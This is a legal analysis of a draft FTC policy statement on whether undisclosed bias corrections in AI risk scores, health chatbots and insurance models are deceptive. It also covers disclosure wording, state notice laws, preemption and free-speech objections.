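BCLP points out that the draft emphasizes disclosure rather than prohibition. A company can design its system to prioritize something other than the most accurate answer if it makes clear that users shouldn't expect that answer. In the passage that Compliance Alliance reprints, the FTC says a company's statements about its model must be truthful and not misleading, and must make clear that the company is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

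According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the warning must be prominent and persistent enough to change people's expectations, and it must be stronger the more it contradicts them. Reed Smith (2026) says companies would have to repeat it. A supplier that advertises "the most accurate triage tool available" would therefore need a much stronger warning than one that advertises a tool for finding patients with unmet needs. The second supplier might not need a warning.

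The FTC gives little guidance on wording. Steptoe quotes the FTC's example, a clear and conspicuous disclosure that a system's outputs "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". But Steptoe reports that boilerplate is unlikely to be enough, and the example itself would be boilerplate if a company copied it, since it doesn't name the objectives. Steptoe suggests naming them, for instance by saying the system puts compliance with state law first.

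It's also unclear which aims a company has to disclose. The FTC concedes that AI systems often serve several aims at once and that users often expect this. In a footnote, it exempts some refusals to answer and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed argues that the FTC should treat undisclosed safety refusals and undisclosed equity aims alike, because both frustrate a user's request, unless it has evidence that users expect only one of them. Medical software often has mixed aims too. A developer may accept more false alarms from a triage tool so that it misses fewer heart attacks. This can make the tool less accurate overall, but few doctors would call it deceptive.

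### Net impression and the terms of service

The FTC judges a warning by the "net impression" that a product and its marketing leave on a reasonable person. In a joint statement, the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2000) explain that an advertisement makes whatever claims reasonable people take from it, even claims the advertiser didn't mean to make. The FTC (2016) applied the same test to the format of advertisements as well as their words.

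For AI tools, the test also covers the product's design. Hall Render warns that a technically correct disclosure about filtering may not be enough if the user's overall experience suggests that the system works differently. Suppose a triage screen shows "Urgency: 87 out of 100" in large red type, while clause 14 of the license says the supplier may adjust scores for legal reasons. A nurse will still think the patient's urgency is 87, despite the clause.

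Most people don't read terms of service, and those who do usually see them once, before the system has produced anything. In a hospital, the purchasing department accepts the terms, so the nurse may never see them. Sayyed thinks the draft follows settled law on this point and cites cases such as *Removatron*, a 1989 appeals court decision about a hair-removal machine. The court held that a qualification works only if it is prominent and clear enough to change the apparent meaning of a claim and leave an accurate impression.

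Under its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC judges a claim aimed at a specialized group, such as a drug advertisement for doctors, by what a reasonable member of that group would understand. A technical document that would mean nothing to a patient might therefore be an adequate warning for an insurer's actuaries.

### A clinician reading a risk score

When a nurse reads a risk score, both she and the hospital are users of the model. The hospital is the supplier's customer, and the FTC brings deception cases over AI products that organizations buy. One of the cases Sayyed cites is against Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools. The nurse is not the supplier's customer, but she decides how much to rely on the score.

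If the hospital ordered the correction, the supplier hasn't misled it. The nurse may still misunderstand the score, but the hospital can fix that by training its staff. The FTC's theory is stronger if the supplier changed the model without telling the hospital and the score no longer matches its on-screen label.

Suppose the supplier of an extra-care program switches from predicting cost to predicting illness. It could put this warning beside the score:

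> "Since the March update, this score has predicted how ill a patient will be next year instead of what their care will cost, because the old version underestimated how ill Black patients were."

The warning is clear, and it's truthful if the supplier has tested both versions. A nurse would see it when she uses the score. The supplier could show it for a few months and then move it to a permanent label that says what the score predicts.

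But the draft calls for a warning that another aim has taken priority over the one users expect, and this warning doesn't state that. If the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, no other aim has taken priority, and the supplier shouldn't need a warning under the FTC's theory. This warning is still worth including, because a nurse should know what the score predicts.

The draft's standard would be more useful if the supplier had kept predicting cost and added six points to every Black patient's score. An honest supplier would have to disclose the added points, and the hospital's lawyers would probably object at once because this is disparate treatment. In that case, disclosure would protect the hospital from a method it might not have known about.

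### A patient using a health chatbot

The FTC's theory works best for a chatbot that a company sells to the public. The company advertises the product, the patient reads the answers, and she may act on them without asking anyone else. Sayyed criticizes the draft for presuming too much about what matters to consumers, but accepts that the FTC can usually presume health or safety claims are material.

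Suppose the company fears a discrimination suit and trains its chatbot to give people of every race the same advice. Black men get prostate cancer more often than other men, and at younger ages, so some guidelines suggest that they discuss screening earlier. A Black man who asks when to do so now gets the answer meant for the average man. None of the state rules described so far clearly requires this, but a nervous company might do it anyway. An honest warning might be:

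> "This chatbot gives the same medical advice to people of every race, even when race affects their risk, because we want to avoid breaking state discrimination laws."

This notice would probably meet the standard if it stayed above the chat box throughout the conversation, because it states the aim, the reason and the drawback. If the company's advertisements promised accurate, personal advice, the company might also have to repeat the warning in each answer that the policy altered. A single notice when the patient signs up would very likely fail the standard.

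Few companies would want to publish that sentence. They would more likely retrain the chatbot to mention relevant differences in risk, which would be better for the patient. The draft could help in a case like this, although ordinary advertising law might already cover it.

Sayyed says the FTC should support its claims about what consumers believe with evidence such as surveys and copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took from it. The company could use the same method to check whether its warning works. If most people who saw the warning still thought the chatbot tailored its advice to them, the warning would need to be stronger.

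### An applicant who never sees the model

An insurer buys an underwriting model and uses it on an applicant, who sees only a price or a decision.

The deception theory mostly fails for the insurer. If it bought the model to comply with Colorado's SB 21-169, it knows that compliance is one of the model's aims, and it employs people who can read technical documents. But a supplier could still mislead a different insurer. Suppose the supplier advertises the best available prediction of early death, removes a useful variable to comply with Colorado's law, and ships the same version to a Nebraska insurer without disclosing the removal. The Nebraska insurer asked for accurate predictions and has no reason to expect the change. The supplier could solve this problem with a short note in the model's documentation.

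The theory is even weaker for the applicant, because nobody told her anything about the model. That would change if the insurer's website said "our AI finds the most accurate price for you". Even then, the FTC probably couldn't act against an insurer that its state regulates.

If the insurer wanted to warn her anyway, it could write:

> "We set this price without using your credit history, which helps predict claims, because using it might break Colorado's law against unfair discrimination."

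This disclosure would be prominent enough if it appeared above the price, and a driver with excellent credit might use it to look for a cheaper policy. But it wouldn't correct a false expectation, because the insurer never created one. The word "might" also matters because SB 21-169 can allow a variable whose effect on prices matches the insurer's losses. An insurer that said the law *required* it to stop considering credit could be wrongly attributing its own caution to the state.

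Existing notices wouldn't fill this gap. Federal credit-reporting law requires an insurer to notify an applicant if it denies her coverage or charges her more because of her credit report. Once the insurer stops using credit, that duty no longer applies, so it may not tell a driver that the change raised her price.

### Notices that states already require

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a hospital, clinic or doctor's practice produces with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice goes at the beginning of a letter or email and stays on the screen throughout an online chat. In a phone call, the patient hears it at the start and the end.

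The placement these rules require is close to what the FTC seems to want, but the content they require isn't. A patient learns that AI wrote the message but doesn't learn what the developer trained the AI to aim for. By the FTC's reasoning, the notice could make things worse, because the agency thinks people assume an AI tool is trying to give the best possible answer.

AB 3030 also has gaps. A provider doesn't need to include the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills, or risk scores that only nurses see. It may not cover companies that sell health chatbots directly to the public either.

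Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, usually by the day treatment begins, and Colorado will require a general notice about advanced technologies. Neither notice has to describe a bias correction, so neither would meet the draft's standard. But a provider could add a sentence about the system's aims to its existing notice.

Some states require developers to give their customers documents that come closer to what users would have to be told. California's SB 503 covers efforts to reduce bias, and Colorado's AI Act covers material updates, though it exempts many health care suppliers. A hospital could learn from these documents what changed and why, but a nurse wouldn't get the information unless the hospital passed it on.

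### Hall Render's advice to health systems

Hall Render's July 2026 analysis recommends that health systems ask suppliers about:

- the tool's intended use, known limitations and risk of hallucination
- how the supplier validated it
- any filtering or steering of outputs, and any safety guardrails
- how the supplier updates it, and any changes that could materially affect its outputs
- whether the hospital can audit it, and how the supplier reports incidents.

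The questions about updates are probably the most useful for learning about bias corrections, because a hospital may choose a tool carefully and then receive a different model in a routine update. Hall Render also wants hospitals to validate each tool for their own use, monitor its outputs and have a process for escalating problems. A hospital that does this might notice a correction even if the supplier doesn't mention it.

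The firm suggests contract protection against "impermissible steering", but nobody has defined the term, so a supplier could argue that its correction was permissible. A more specific contract would require the supplier to notify the hospital before it changes what a model predicts, adds or removes a variable, or treats any group's scores differently. It could also require the supplier to report error rates for each group before and after the change. The hospital would then get this information whether or not the FTC adopts the draft.

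Hall Render also tells health systems to check their own descriptions of AI tools. If a hospital promises patients "objective" AI triage, that is the hospital's own claim, and nothing in the supplier's documents will correct it.

### When the warning is the misleading part

The FTC says companies may keep their equity aims quiet to "hide the loss of accuracy they necessitate", as quoted in IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*. This assumes there is a loss, but the extra-care model got better at finding ill patients when it predicted illness instead of cost. If a supplier made this change and warned hospitals that its tool "prioritizes equity over accuracy", the warning would be false for hospitals that wanted to find their sickest patients.

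Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a technology trade group, says its members already test for bias and correct it as part of their work. He gives the example of fine-tuning facial recognition so that it works equally well on Black and white faces. A warning that described this as a departure from accuracy would mislead buyers, because the change is an improvement. The draft requires disclosures to be truthful, so it wouldn't excuse such a warning, but a cautious supplier might use one anyway because it sounds like what the FTC wants.

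A misleading warning could also harm patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors find 60 of every 100 urgent cases without a triage tool, 70 with the old version of the tool, and 80 with the corrected version. If the warning makes doctors ignore the corrected tool for half of their patients, they will find only 70, the same as with the old version. Doctors might instead ignore the warning, as they already do with many of the alerts in hospital software, in which case it would do little harm but also inform no one.

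There is also a constitutional objection. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that the FTC would be compelling companies to announce that they had put ideology before accuracy. The government has more room to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid the problem by expressly accepting accurate, factual descriptions of what a system aims to do.

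The three groups suggest publishing model cards, which are short standardized descriptions of a model, and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Publishing a system prompt would reveal an instruction to ignore race, but not a change the developer made through training, and many risk scores have no system prompt. A model card would be more useful to a hospital because it could list what the model predicts, which variables it uses and how often it is wrong for each group, so the hospital could judge the correction.

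## Whether the draft could override state rules in court

The draft can't override a state law, because a policy statement isn't law. Section 5 of the FTC Act could, but probably only if a state left a company no honest way to comply, and none of the health care and insurance rules described so far seems to do that. The First Amendment also limits the FTC's theory, though it protects chatbot output much more than risk scores and underwriting models.

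### Whether a policy statement can displace state law

When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails. Congress sometimes specifies in a statute which state laws it overrides, as it did for cigarette advertising. If Congress says nothing, a court can still find implied preemption, meaning that the federal law overrides the state law because the two conflict.

The FTC relies on implied preemption. It concedes in the draft that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law", as the state attorneys general point out. But it argues, in a passage quoted by Reed Smith, that a state law is implicitly preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The agency adds that a law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. The draft contains little else on preemption.

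The state attorneys general answer that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law. They cite *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, a 1986 Supreme Court case. The Federal Communications Commission had tried to make states use its rules on how telephone companies write off equipment, even when the states were setting local rates. The Court ruled for the states, reasoning that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to override a state's law, until Congress gives it that power.

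The FTC has some power to override state rules, but it would have to issue a binding rule against specific deceptive practices instead of a policy statement. That process takes about seven years, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In the 1980s, the FTC's Credit Practices Rule banned some aggressive debt-collection tactics that certain states allowed. Creditors sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule because it displaced only state laws that directly conflicted with it.

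Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the draft to a 2005 FCC policy statement, which set out principles for an open internet and said they weren't rules. Three years later the FCC tried to enforce them against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. An appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010, saying that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The comparison is good but imperfect, because the FCC had no statute that clearly covered Comcast's conduct, while the FTC could at least base a case on Section 5.

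The FTC could accept all of this and reply that Section 5 itself displaces the state law, and that the draft only explains how. A judge would then have to interpret Section 5. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges don't have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The agency's view can still persuade them if it is thorough, consistent and well reasoned, but the draft supports its view with only a few sentences and one citation, which probably won't be enough.

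Moriarty notes that the FTC worded its claim carefully. The FTC never says that the FTC Act preempts anything, and the phrase "to the extent it conflicts" leaves open whether any state law conflicts. The FTC's announcement goes a little further by applying the same phrase to laws like Colorado's.

### Whether a company can obey both laws

Courts recognize two kinds of conflict between state and federal law. One is impossibility, where nobody can comply with both. The other arises when a state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

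Impossibility is hard to prove. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules let Florida growers pick avocados that California considered too low in oil to sell. The Supreme Court found no impossibility because the growers could meet both standards by leaving the fruit on the trees longer.

A later case, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), is closer to the FTC's dispute because it was about warnings. A patient lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and sued under state law because the label hadn't warned adequately of the danger. The manufacturer argued that federal drug law prevented it from changing the label. The Court disagreed, because the company could have added a stronger warning without waiting for federal approval, and called impossibility "a demanding defense". It also gave little weight to the Food and Drug Administration's own statement that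 such lawsuits conflicted with federal law. The ACLU (2026) cites the case against the draft on both points.

An AI supplier can also comply with both laws by changing its model to satisfy the state and telling its customers about the change to satisfy the FTC. Moriarty thinks that by allowing this, the draft implicitly gives up the argument that complying with both is impossible. A good disclosure may be difficult to write, but not impossible.

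The FTC would be right that Section 5 of the FTC Act overrides a state law that actually required deception. Suppose a state ordered suppliers to raise some patients' risk scores and forbade them to tell the hospitals. If Section 5 required suppliers to disclose the change, they couldn't obey both laws, and Section 5 would prevail. A court might strike down only the ban on telling hospitals and leave the rest of the state law in force.

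Three critics of the draft, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, accept that obeying a state law is no defense to breaking a federal one, but they object that the FTC hasn't identified a state law that requires deception. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, goes further and calls it false to suggest that companies may violate Section 5 by complying with state AI laws. But the FTC makes a narrower claim, that a company that secretly steers its model may be deceiving people and that state law doesn't excuse the deception. That could be true even if every state AI law is valid.

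### The argument that state rules get in the way

Since a company can disclose its changes, the FTC needs the obstacle argument. The only preemption case the draft cites is *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988). Michigan required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term debt or other securities. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced this requirement.

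The Natural Gas Act had given a federal agency comprehensive control over wholesale gas rates and pipeline facilities, including tools to examine how companies financed their pipelines, so Michigan was regulating something the agency already supervised. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that Section 5 is not comparable because it is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and doesn't put the FTC in charge of how companies design AI.

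The FTC could make a better argument using Arnold & Porter's suggestion that state liability pushes developers to make changes they find hard to disclose. If so, the state law would increase the deception that Congress wanted to stop.

The FTC has little evidence that developers respond to state law by hiding what they did. Even if some do, a law that gives people a reason to deceive isn't usually an obstacle to the law against deception. For example, a sales tax gives a shop a reason to advertise a price that leaves out the tax. The FTC might sue the shop over its advertisement, but the state could still tax sales.

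Moriarty has further reasons for doubt. Later cases have narrowed the approach in *Schneidewind*, and at least one conservative justice wants to abandon it. Moriarty presumably means Clarence Thomas, who rejected it in a separate opinion in *Wyeth*. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty also argues that a company could have obeyed even Colorado's original AI Act without undermining the FTC Act.

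Courts still use the doctrine. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down parts of Arizona's immigration law partly because they were obstacles to federal policy. But immigration is mostly a federal matter, while states have long had their own laws against deception and discrimination. TechFreedom said in its March letter that courts have traditionally let state laws on deceptive practices apply alongside Section 5 unless the two can't coexist. The state attorneys general add that states have applied their discrimination laws to new technologies, including software, without creating the impossible situations the FTC describes.

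### A New Jersey hospital and a Colorado insurer

New Jersey's disparate-impact rules are a fair test of the draft in health care because they can lead a hospital to use a slightly less accurate model. For example, a for-profit hospital that fears a lawsuit might replace its triage model with one that has a smaller racial gap but misses a few more of the sickest patients.

The hospital can obey both laws, since New Jersey's rules don't stop it or its supplier from explaining the change. The FTC could still call the rules an obstacle, because they encourage a less accurate model and don't require anyone to disclose the change. But the rules also let a hospital keep a model it needs if no suitable alternative exists, and they give it good reason to ask its supplier what has changed, so they don't seem to frustrate a federal policy against deception.

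New Jersey would also benefit in court from a presumption that state and local health rules can coexist with federal ones. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), when it upheld a Florida county's rules for blood plasma donors although the federal government already regulated plasma centers. The Court found no good evidence of a conflict. The FTC would have to overcome the same presumption without a federal regulation on triage models.

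If a Colorado car insurer stops using credit records in underwriting because of SB 21-169, the state's law against unfair discrimination in insurance, it can tell its customers, so it can comply with both state and federal law. The state must keep the insurer's filings confidential, but the insurer can publish the same information.

The obstacle argument is somewhat stronger in Colorado than in New Jersey. Credit records may predict claims well, so the loss of accuracy could be real, and the confidentiality clause makes it harder for customers to learn of the change from the state. But SB 21-169 lets an insurer defend a price gap that reflects its losses, so it doesn't clearly require the insurer to drop an accurate variable. A court might not reach this argument, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act stops a general federal law like Section 5 from overriding a state insurance law.

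The FTC would have a simpler case against a supplier that sold its Colorado model to a Nebraska insurer without disclosing the change. That case could leave Colorado's law as it is.

### Free speech and chatbots

The First Amendment gives commercial speech, such as advertising, less protection than other speech, and the FTC's power over deception depends on that difference. Szóka, Jung and Boulton argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* (2026) that the FTC can police how an AI company sells its chatbot but not how balanced the chatbot's answers are. They say that when a chatbot answers a question about history, its developer is speaking and usually isn't selling anything.

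Szóka and colleagues give an example from 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined because he saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". Szóka and colleagues think the FTC would have the same trouble with Anthropic's claim that Claude is accurate, because it would have to decide which of Claude's answers are true. They also consider most of the slogans in the draft to be puffery, or boasts too vague to prove false.

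Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the FTC is taking one side of a political argument, because the draft singles out "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices" as suspect aims. They warn that a future commission could treat a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccine safety the same way.

They also argue that the draft could restrain speech even though it binds no one, and cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It couldn't ban the books, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and distributors stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held this to be unconstitutional censorship. The FTC's draft is less direct, because it doesn't list particular answers or products that companies must withdraw.

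Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the draft with a 1978 FTC proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. Congress responded to that proposal by cutting back the agency's powers.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. This is a good answer, and many of the critics accept the principle. Free Press says the FTC should enforce the law against deceptive claims about a product's "verifiable" performance. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF approve of the FTC's past cases over facial recognition, weapons scanners and the "robot lawyer".

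Szóka and colleagues also accept that the FTC can act against some health claims. They describe a case against Agora Financial, which advertised a book about reversing type 2 diabetes. In 2020 a federal court in Maryland declined to judge whether the book's medical theory was correct, but it found two advertising claims plainly false. One was that the method had nothing to do with changing your diet, when part of it did. The other was that scientists had proved the method worked in 28 days.

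The same distinction would apply to a health chatbot. If a company advertised that its chatbot followed a particular set of cancer-screening guidelines, the FTC could check whether it did. If the company promised only "honest" answers, the FTC would have to judge the answers themselves, and the free-speech objection would be much stronger.

### Whether the objection covers risk scores

The objection is weaker for a risk score or an underwriting model. The ACLU compares a developer's choices about a chatbot's tone, topics and sources to a newspaper's editorial decisions, but it considers decisions about health care, credit, housing and jobs to be conduct, which governments can regulate even if software makes the decisions. It cites *Pittsburgh Press*, a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court treated hiring discrimination as illegal commercial activity and let a city stop a newspaper from running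 job advertisements in separate columns for men and women.

A supplier could reply that a score is information and therefore speech. It might cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. The argument has some chance, but the government already regulates the accuracy of similar products. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile reports on people to take reasonable steps to make them accurate. Courts have repeatedly upheld the Act, according to the ACLU, and the FTC has used it against RealPage and RentGrow over inaccurate tenant-screening reports.

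If the government can require a report on a tenant to be accurate, it can surely stop a supplier from lying about what its risk score predicts. The FTC could check such a claim against the supplier's records and test data without taking a political position. It could also require a plainly factual disclosure, such as "This score no longer includes an adjustment for race".

The ACLU's distinction helps the states as well as the FTC. The FTC suggests in the draft that anti-discrimination laws restrict truthful speech, but if using a biased triage score is conduct, New Jersey can regulate it without regulating what anyone says. Free-speech law therefore probably wouldn't settle a dispute over a hospital's risk score, and the court would have to decide whether there was any deception and whether the two laws conflict.

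### Supporters of preemption who oppose the draft

MLex reports that among people who want federal law to replace state AI rules, some doubt the draft will work and others fear it violates free speech.

In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a free-market think tank, Purnell and Thierer (2026) agree with the FTC that state AI laws are becoming a problem. They say more than 1,800 AI-related proposals are pending nationwide, mostly in the states. A developer can't build fifty versions of the same model, so the strictest rules in a large state such as California can end up applying everywhere. They want Congress to set a national framework and would leave states to enforce their general laws against fraud and consumer harm.

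But they reject the FTC's deception theory. They argue that a state forcing an ideology on a company is very different from a company choosing one for itself. To enforce the theory, the FTC would have to compare a developer's stated views with its code and its model's answers, and judge whether the model reflects those views properly. They point out that nobody expects the makers of a video game to declare its politics before selling it.

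The comparison with video games is reasonable for a chatbot but not for a hospital's triage model. A player can see a game's story and read reviews, but a nurse can't tell from a triage score whether the model was predicting illness or cost. Purnell and Thierer also accept the FTC's view that Colorado requires AI systems to put demographic outcomes ahead of accuracy, but the law's text doesn't support that view. But their preferred solution is legally much safer than the draft, since Congress could specify which state laws it wanted to displace.

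### How the question could reach a judge

If the FTC sued a company, the judge would first ask whether the company had misled anyone. If it had, the company might argue that it changed its model to obey a state law, and the FTC would reply that the state never told it to keep the change secret. The judge could accept that reply and rule for the FTC without deciding whether Section 5 overrides the state law. Preemption would matter if the FTC asked for an order barring a change the state required.

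The Justice Department could sue a state instead. The task force that President Trump's order created can challenge state AI laws that conflict with what Moriarty quotes as "existing Federal regulations". Such a suit would raise preemption directly, and the Department wouldn't have to find a company that had deceived its customers. But the suit would have to rely on Section 5, since the draft isn't a regulation. The ACLU argues that courts decide these conflicts on detailed facts about a specific state law, which would be hard to supply if no company had yet faced a conflict between that law and Section 5.

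The question could also come up in xAI's April 2026 suit against Colorado, which the Justice Department joined. The Department's claim is based on equal protection rather than a conflict with Section 5, and the challenge also relies on the First Amendment, according to Purnell and Thierer. If the case continues against Colorado's new Act, the Department could add a Section 5 argument. But its equal-protection argument may be the greater threat to state rules on disparate impact, because disclosure wouldn't cure an equal-protection violation and the McCarran-Ferguson Act can't protect a state law from the Constitution.

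A company could also raise preemption as a defense. If New Jersey sued a hospital's supplier over a biased triage model, for example, the supplier could argue that Section 5 prevented it from correcting the bias. Arnold & Porter think some companies may welcome this kind of argument against a growing number of state rules. But the argument would be awkward to make, because the supplier would have to say that it couldn't fix its model without deceiving its customers, even though the FTC says a clear disclosure could prevent the deception.

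The draft could also change what companies do even if no court rules on it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that an FTC investigation is expensive enough to influence a company even when the legal theory behind it is weak. A supplier might leave a biased model uncorrected to avoid attention from the FTC, and then have no good defense if a state sued it for discrimination.
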